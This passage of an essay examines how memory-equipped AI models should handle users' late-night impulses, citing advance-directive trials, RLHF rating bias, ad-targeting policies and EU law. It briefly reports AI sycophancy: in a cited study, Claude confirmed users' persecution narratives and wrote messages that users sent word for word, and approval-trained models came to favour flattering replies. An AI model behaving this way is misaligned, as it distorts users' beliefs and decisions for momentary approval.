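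Researchers could find the limit by randomly varying how often an assistant asks users to confirm a wish. They would need to record how many users answer, how many turn memory off, and whether those who confirmed a wish still stand by it a month later. Counting only the answers would favour leading questions, which are quick to agree with.

Raising the subject can also do harm. For someone who ruminates, being asked "Do you still want to resign?" every few days would set off the same thoughts again. A user might be sharing their screen with a colleague, or have had a good week and not want to think about the bad one. The assistant should therefore ask only once, in a conversation the user has started, and accept "I don't want to talk about it" as an answer. After that, it should keep the letter unsent and wait for the user to raise the subject, unless new advice depends on it. It shouldn't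 treat silence as a yes or a no, because many of Harrison's consumers responded only when someone contacted them.

### Deciding before the episode

While they are well, some people with severe mental illness write down how they want others to treat them if they lose the ability to decide. These documents, called psychiatric advance directives, may list early signs of relapse, ways of coping, and treatments the person would accept or refuse.

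Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, tested these directives with 394 adults in three French cities. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and had been hospitalized against their will in the past year. The researchers offered half of them a directive form and help from a peer worker, someone with their own experience of mental illness. The others received their usual care and information about directives.

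| Over the following year | Offered a peer worker | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Used a directive in a crisis | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| Had a compulsory admission | 27.0% | 39.9% |

The large reduction in compulsory admissions may not come mainly from clinicians following the directives. The group offered help had 26 fewer people with a compulsory admission, and only 29 of its members used a directive in a crisis. For the directives to explain the whole difference, nearly every one of those uses would have had to prevent an admission. Talking to a peer and learning to recognise early signs probably helped too. Participants and their doctors also knew who was in which group, which could have influenced decisions about admission.

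Other trials are less consistent. Tinland and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five trials in which advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 25%. But *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* describes a multicentre study that failed to reproduce an earlier success with plans agreed between patients and their care teams. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion* covers six trials of shared decision-making, a broader category that includes such plans, and reports only a weak link with fewer compulsory admissions.

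A self-binding directive goes further because its writer consents in advance to involuntary treatment and can't revoke that consent in the circumstances it covers, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains. These documents are also known as Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law has provided for them since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023).

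The obvious objection to self-binding directives is that the doctor would be treating a patient who is saying no. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the views of 565 people in Britain with the condition. Of these, 82% supported the directives, and most supporters said illness distorted their thinking. Among the 65 who rejected them, 40% said their thinking when unwell was still valid.

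The majority is impressive but calls for some caution. Only 5.6% of the people who received the survey completed it, and the question began, "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. Respondents were also presumably well enough to fill in a questionnaire, so the results mostly reflect what people think when they are well enough to write a directive, rather than when it would overrule them.

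Nearly all of the 37 undecided respondents worried about practical matters, such as how to draft and carry out a directive. Somebody has to judge whether the episode has begun. Gergel and colleagues say the main concern is making sure the person really has lost the capacity to decide, particularly when a directive calls for early treatment. A tired employee at 1:40 a.m. normally has that capacity, and an assistant isn't qualified to find otherwise. This rules out an assistant that refuses to help because of what the user said in March, whatever one thinks about the authority of earlier selves over later ones.

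### A milder version for an assistant

An assistant could still follow a weaker instruction, such as this one, which the user might write on a quiet Sunday:

"If I ask you after 11 p.m. to help me quit, write the letter but don't send it. Remind me once about the exam in spring, and ask me again two days later. If I tell you to send it anyway, send it."

The instruction takes effect based on the subject and the hour, so the assistant doesn't have to judge whether the user is in their right mind. Its last sentence lets the user make the final decision that night. This makes the instruction easy to override, but the one sec results suggest that people often take an easy way out of an impulse when offered one.

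Users could ask for a firmer version in which the override works only after an hour. That might prevent a few bad resignations, but the delay would be dangerous if it covered every large decision, because someone leaving a violent partner at 2 a.m. needs help immediately. An instruction to ignore night-time moods should also never apply to a statement about suicide.

The instruction also needs an end date, and the date of the exam is a natural choice. Without one, the instruction may outlive its purpose, like Illingworth's rule about peer-reviewed work. If the user's department closes before the exam, the reminder would be worse than useless, so the assistant should drop it as soon as it learns about the closure.

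Few people would write such an instruction unprompted. In the French trial, people offered help were nearly eight times as likely to complete a directive as those who weren't. An assistant could offer to draft an instruction after the second late-night message, on a day when the user is already talking about work. But Tinland and colleagues chose peer workers partly because they thought health professionals were more likely to exert undue influence, and an assistant that suggests the wording could also exert it. The assistant might begin with an open question, such as "How would you like me to handle this if it happens again?"

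### The controls users have now

Current assistants offer parts of this. ChatGPT's memory summary lets users correct what it has stored and, according to OpenAI, say which topics to bring up and when, which is close to an instruction given in advance. According to Mistral AI's *Make Memory work for you* (2025), the company's assistant, Le Chat, links each recalled memory to its source. A user who got advice based on "wants to resign" could then see that the memory came from one message sent at 1:40 a.m.

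| Control | What the user has to do | Effect on the resignation message |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary or incognito chat | Choose it before starting to write | The assistant makes no note of it |
| Memory summary | Open the page and notice the entry | The user can correct or dismiss it |
| Instruction about topics | Think of the topic in advance | The note stays, but shouldn't come up uninvited |
| Link to the source | Follow it when a note affects an answer | The user sees the original words and can delete the note |
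| Off switch | Turn memory off | The assistant stops using the note, and the spring plan too |

Most of these require foresight or tidiness, and people have little of either at 1:40 a.m. The summary may also leave things out, because OpenAI says it shows the highlights of the information ChatGPT has. A user could find nothing about resigning and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had no record of it. Joshi similarly found in 2025 that ChatGPT's account of the information it had didn't fully match its list of saved memories.

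Stored instructions also didn't always work. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask questions one at a time, and it saved the preference several times but didn't reliably follow it. ChatGPT's memory has changed since then, but an instruction about resignation letters has to work on the one night it's needed. The rule against sending should therefore be built into the software that sends messages, so that it doesn't depend on the language model following it.

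OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many people open the memory summary or edit it. The nearest evidence is a survey about phone use, reported in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025). In it, 69.7% of participants felt that they overused their phones, but only 20.2% had ever tried an app that limits use. Apart from not knowing about such apps or simply not using them, the main reason for not trying one was not wanting restrictions. Memory controls may be more popular because they restrict the assistant rather than the user, but a user who leaves a note in place hasn't necessarily approved it.

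### The resignation message, with a second question

Suppose the user has given the Sunday instruction and writes at 1:40 a.m. on Wednesday, 3 June, "I'm done with this job, help me resign tomorrow." The assistant writes a short, polite letter and adds, "You asked me to mention the exam in spring. I can keep this as a draft and ask you about it on Friday, or send it now." The user replies, "Fine. Friday."

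On Friday afternoon, the user opens a chat to plan their revision. The assistant helps with the timetable and then says, "There's a draft letter here from Wednesday. Do you want to send it, keep it or delete it?" The user answers, "God, delete it. But I can't do another month of these nights."

The assistant deletes the draft and asks, "Should I remember what you said about the night shifts, or leave it out?" The user says, "Remember it until the exam." The note might read: "5 June: deleted the resignation letter drafted on 3 June. Says they can't do another month of night shifts. Keep until the exam." If the user had said "Send it" on Friday, the assistant would have sent the letter without bringing up the exam again.

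## Who gains from modelling impulses

Waiting until Friday served the user but may not have served the company that runs the assistant. On Wednesday night, the user might have preferred an assistant that cheered them on and sent the letter at once, and they might have stayed longer and come back the next night to talk about it. A company that learns from ratings or earns money from attention can therefore give momentary wishes more weight than the user would, even if nobody there intends it.

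### Ratings given on the spot

Companies train assistants partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they liked. If people rate an answer as soon as they have read it, they can't yet know what effects it will have.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reply congratulates the user and sends the resignation, while another writes the letter and offers to keep it as a draft. On the night, users give the first reply 5 stars and the second 4. A week later, those who still want to leave would give the same ratings, but those who have changed their minds would give the first reply 1 star and the second 5. If a share *f* of users have changed their minds, the average ratings after a week are

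- 5 − 4*f* for the reply that sends the letter
- 4 + *f* for the reply that keeps a draft

The draft wins once *f* exceeds 0.2. Training on the first night's ratings favours sending the letter, however many users later regret it.

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues try to correct this by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the advice. They tested the method on three tasks in which a model acts as a consultant, and ran experiments with people. Training on this hindsight feedback left users significantly better off than training on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. So pleasing people and helping them may conflict less than the example suggests.

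The method depends on an accurate simulation, though. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and a resignation can have consequences for years. The simulator would also have to predict whether the wish to resign will last. If it predicted that everyone who resigns at night regrets it by the weekend, training would teach the model to discourage all of them, including those who were right to resign.

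An assistant with memory could collect real hindsight from users instead. When it asks on Friday whether to send, keep or delete the letter, it could also ask whether Wednesday's reply helped. This is another reason to keep Wednesday's message for a few days.

Data from real conversations suggest that immediate approval can be a poor guide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, in which relying on the assistant could distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle, and the problem became more common over time.

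Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Some of the patterns resemble the resignation case. Claude confirmed users' stories of persecution, made firm moral judgements about third parties, and wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. A user who believes their manager is forcing them out might get all three kinds of response in one night.

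Sharma and colleagues say only that the ratings may point to a tension between what users like now and what serves them later. Conversations with potential for harm may not have caused any, and some people may have liked them because they got help they needed. A rating of the conversation also doesn't show whether someone regretted acting on it. For example, a user may approve of a message to their partner at midnight and regret sending it by noon.

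Still, a company that trained on such ratings without correction would reward some of the wrong conversations. This may be one source of memory-induced sycophancy, because a stored wish makes it easier for the assistant to predict what the user wants to hear.

### What advertisers can reach

Advertising gives companies a more direct interest in momentary wishes. In the catalogue study, customers who ordered on cold days bought more coats that they later returned, and an advertiser who pays for clicks or orders has reason to reach people on such days. Conversations with an assistant can reveal a wish while the user still has it.

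OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose content and ads from 16 December. The main rules, with Meta's as MacRumors (2025) reported them at the time, are these:

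| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| What can influence ads | The current chat, plus past chats and memories if the user's settings allow it | Conversations with the assistant, across linked Meta accounts |
| Sensitive subjects | No ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics | No targeting based on health, political views, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership |
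| How to avoid it | Turn off personalisation, use a temporary chat, pay for Plus or Pro, or accept lower limits on the free plan | Don't use the assistant |
| Where it doesn't apply | Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | The EU, the UK and South Korea |

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that, with memory and ad personalisation on, ChatGPT "may save and use memories" when it selects an ad. Users can stop ChatGPT from using past chats and memory for ads and leave other personalisation on. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that asks users to opt in to personalised ads, but doesn't say which countries the prompt covers.

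Meta's announcement covers the conversations themselves, so a remark can influence ads even if the assistant never saves a memory of it. EMARKETER reports that encrypted WhatsApp and Messenger conversations are exempt. It also reports that Meta earns more than 95% of its revenue from advertising, and that Google had not used Gemini chats for ad targeting when Meta announced its plan.

Meta excludes certain subjects from the information it uses to target ads, while OpenAI restricts the conversations in which ads may appear. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, rule out ads in conversations that show grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A passing reference to one of these doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation. A user who writes "I can't cope with another night like this" might therefore see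 no ads, while one who writes "I'm done with this job" might still see them.

Suppose OpenAI shows no ads that night, but ChatGPT stores the memory "User wants to resign". The next day, the user asks how to lay out a CV. OpenAI bans ads for individual vacancies but allows ads for sites that list them, so the memory could help select an ad for a job site. The ad might be useful, or it might revive an impulse the user had dropped. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether a memory from a conversation too sensitive for ads may influence ads in other conversations.

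Neither company's published rules describe storing users' moods to sell more. OpenAI says its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and don't affect answers. Advertisers see total views and clicks, but no chats or memories. Showing a user an ad for a job site is documented practice if the user's settings allow it. The rules don't show the assistant giving career advice that favours an advertiser, though critics may fear it.

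The fear still has some basis. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to oversee and suspend Meta's use of AI conversations. EPIC argues that these conversations are far more sensitive than ordinary behavioural data because they can reveal relationships and mental health concerns. It also objects that Meta launched its AI features in September 2023 but disclosed this use two years later. Meta said it would not use conversations from before 16 December 2025, which answers part of the objection. But excluding health as a subject doesn't remove every sign of a low mood, since a user can reveal one while asking about flights.

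### Nine minutes that could mean two things

A company that sells no ads can also misjudge impulses. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform that tries to give users what is good for them but can measure only how much they use it. Its users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment may differ from what they want overall.

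A much simpler example shows the difficulty. Suppose a user opens an assistant to solve a problem, which takes 5 minutes and is worth 6 points to them. After that, they continue for another minute with probability *p*, on impulse, and face the same chance again after each extra minute. Each one costs them a point, perhaps in lost sleep. The expected number of extra minutes is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*). The conversation is therefore worth

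6 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

| Chance of continuing, *p* | Expected length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 minutes | 5 points |
| 0.8 | 9 minutes | 2 points |
| 0.85 | 10.7 minutes | 0.3 points |
| 0.9 | 14 minutes | −3 points |

As the assistant becomes harder to put down, use rises steadily and the user benefits less. Once *p* passes 6/7, or about 0.86, a user who can foresee this is better off never opening it, so use suddenly drops from about 11 minutes to none. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, too, users can have long sessions with very little benefit, and can quit "cold turkey" after changes that had kept raising engagement.

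More use can also mean that users are better off. If the assistant learned to solve a harder problem that takes 8 minutes and is worth 9 points, a user with *p* at 0.5 would stay for 9 minutes and gain 8 points. The platform would record 9 minutes for this user, the same as for the user with *p* at 0.8, who gained 2 points. In the full model too, whether extra engagement makes users happier depends on what the platform changed to get it.

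An assistant that brings up last night's outburst when the user is chatting at 11 p.m. could increase *p*, while one that brings up the spring plan when the user asks about a course could make the useful part more valuable. If success is measured by time spent, memory might look successful in both cases. Return visits, which *System-2 Recommenders* uses, would be more informative than time spent, as long as the assistant didn't prompt them.

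### Why a provider might prefer lasting usefulness

Providers can reply that they lose money when users leave, so they have reason to care about what people still value next month. OpenAI says in its advertising principles, "We don't optimize for time spent", and says it puts user trust ahead of revenue. In March 2026, it reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads.

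The way users pay makes a difference too. Let *n* be the number of replies a user receives in a month and *c* the cost of producing each one. A subscriber who pays a flat fee *F* brings in

*F* − *cn*

so an extra hour of going over the same bad shift costs the provider money unless it helps to keep the subscriber. If ads bring in an average of *a* per reply, a user on a free plan brings in

(*a* − *c*)*n*

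which rises with every reply once *a* is greater than *c*. OpenAI's offer of a free plan without ads, but with fewer messages, is consistent with this arithmetic. The case that providers want lasting usefulness is therefore stronger for subscriptions than for ads, though even an advertising business loses out if people quit.

However, a provider can't rely on usage figures as a warning. In the example, use kept rising until the user was about to leave. Dismissal rates have a similar weakness, because someone who clicks on an ad during a bad night doesn't dismiss it. A provider would learn more by asking users a week after a purchase whether they're glad they made it.

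Memory can also keep dissatisfied people from leaving. A user who switches assistants after two years may have to explain their diet, projects and family again. A provider could then keep subscribers because switching is tedious, even if its advice suits their moods better than their plans. Making memories easy to export would weaken this effect and strengthen the retention argument.

### The GDPR and an old mood

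The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with a user's recorded mood, whoever profits from it. Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate, kept up to date where necessary, and kept in identifiable form for no longer than their purpose requires. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that EU governments were negotiating amendments in February 2026, so the details may differ from the text adopted in 2016.

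The accuracy rule favours dated notes, because a note such as "On 3 June, the user said they wanted to resign" remains true even if the user changes their mind. The undated note "User wants to resign" may be false by the next morning, and a provider that keeps using it as a current fact should correct or erase it.

An accurate note can still be too old to keep. The storage rule doesn't set a number of days, so the provider has to justify the period by a purpose. A few days would be enough to follow up on a draft letter, while spotting a pattern of bad nights might justify several months. A vague purpose such as "personalisation" could seem to justify almost any period, so it is worth asking for a narrower purpose. Reducing a note's weight over time doesn't satisfy the rule by itself, because a note with 1% of its original weight is still stored.

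Health data have stronger protection. CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, explains that Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing them, with narrow exceptions. One exception is explicit consent. CIPL also explains that the EU's highest court has extended the protection to data from which someone could infer a sensitive characteristic with sufficient likelihood.

"User is being treated for depression" is clearly health data, and "User disliked Tuesday's shift" probably isn't. A collection of notes is harder to classify, because four dated messages about hopeless nights might support an inference about depression that no single message would. The record that best helps an assistant detect a recurring problem may therefore also require the user's explicit consent.

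### Manipulation and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of a person's mood, but not storing a record of it. Article 5(1) bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, a list that doesn't include passing states such as exhaustion. A system that deceived an exhausted user into a ruinous decision might fall under the first ban, but remembering that they were exhausted would not.

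Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act's drafters didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published in September 2026, would address part of this gap for minors. It would require companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

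For adults, the main change would come from the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law. Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. The Commission says the proposal responds to a mandate to tackle, among other things, the exploitation of "consumer vulnerabilities" for commercial purposes (*Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

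Several of its provisions could affect a stored mood:

- Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, for every trader with an online interface. A company couldn't use a note about despair to build a manipulative sales page, whatever data it held lawfully.
- Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling with special categories of data, such as health. The Digital Services Act already does this for online platforms. An ad based on a note about depression would be illegal, but an ad based on "User is fed up with work" might not be.
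- Article 5(3) would recognise that a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" can make someone vulnerable. A bereavement could qualify more easily than one bad shift.

The proposed Article 12 is weaker than the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, which included a wider ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities.

The proposal covers attention as well as purchases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision". An assistant that used last night's sadness to pressure someone into staying for another hour might therefore break the rules, even if the user bought nothing.

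Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the two proposals are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026), a Chinese press report, says a leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act would let users switch off AI features that simulate relationships to keep them talking. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the draft's ten manipulative designs, which include constant pressure to change a choice already made. Repeated requests to turn memory back on could be an example.

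An off switch helps only those who use it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. As with memory controls, the default setting may matter more than the option to change it.

The proposal may also give companies a reason to know less about their users. Article 13 would ban personalised pricing that is likely to cause harm when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a consumer is a minor or vulnerable, but it wouldn't require traders to collect extra data to find out. A provider whose notes record that a user was desperate on 3 June might have that knowledge, and so be subject to a ban that wouldn't apply without the notes.
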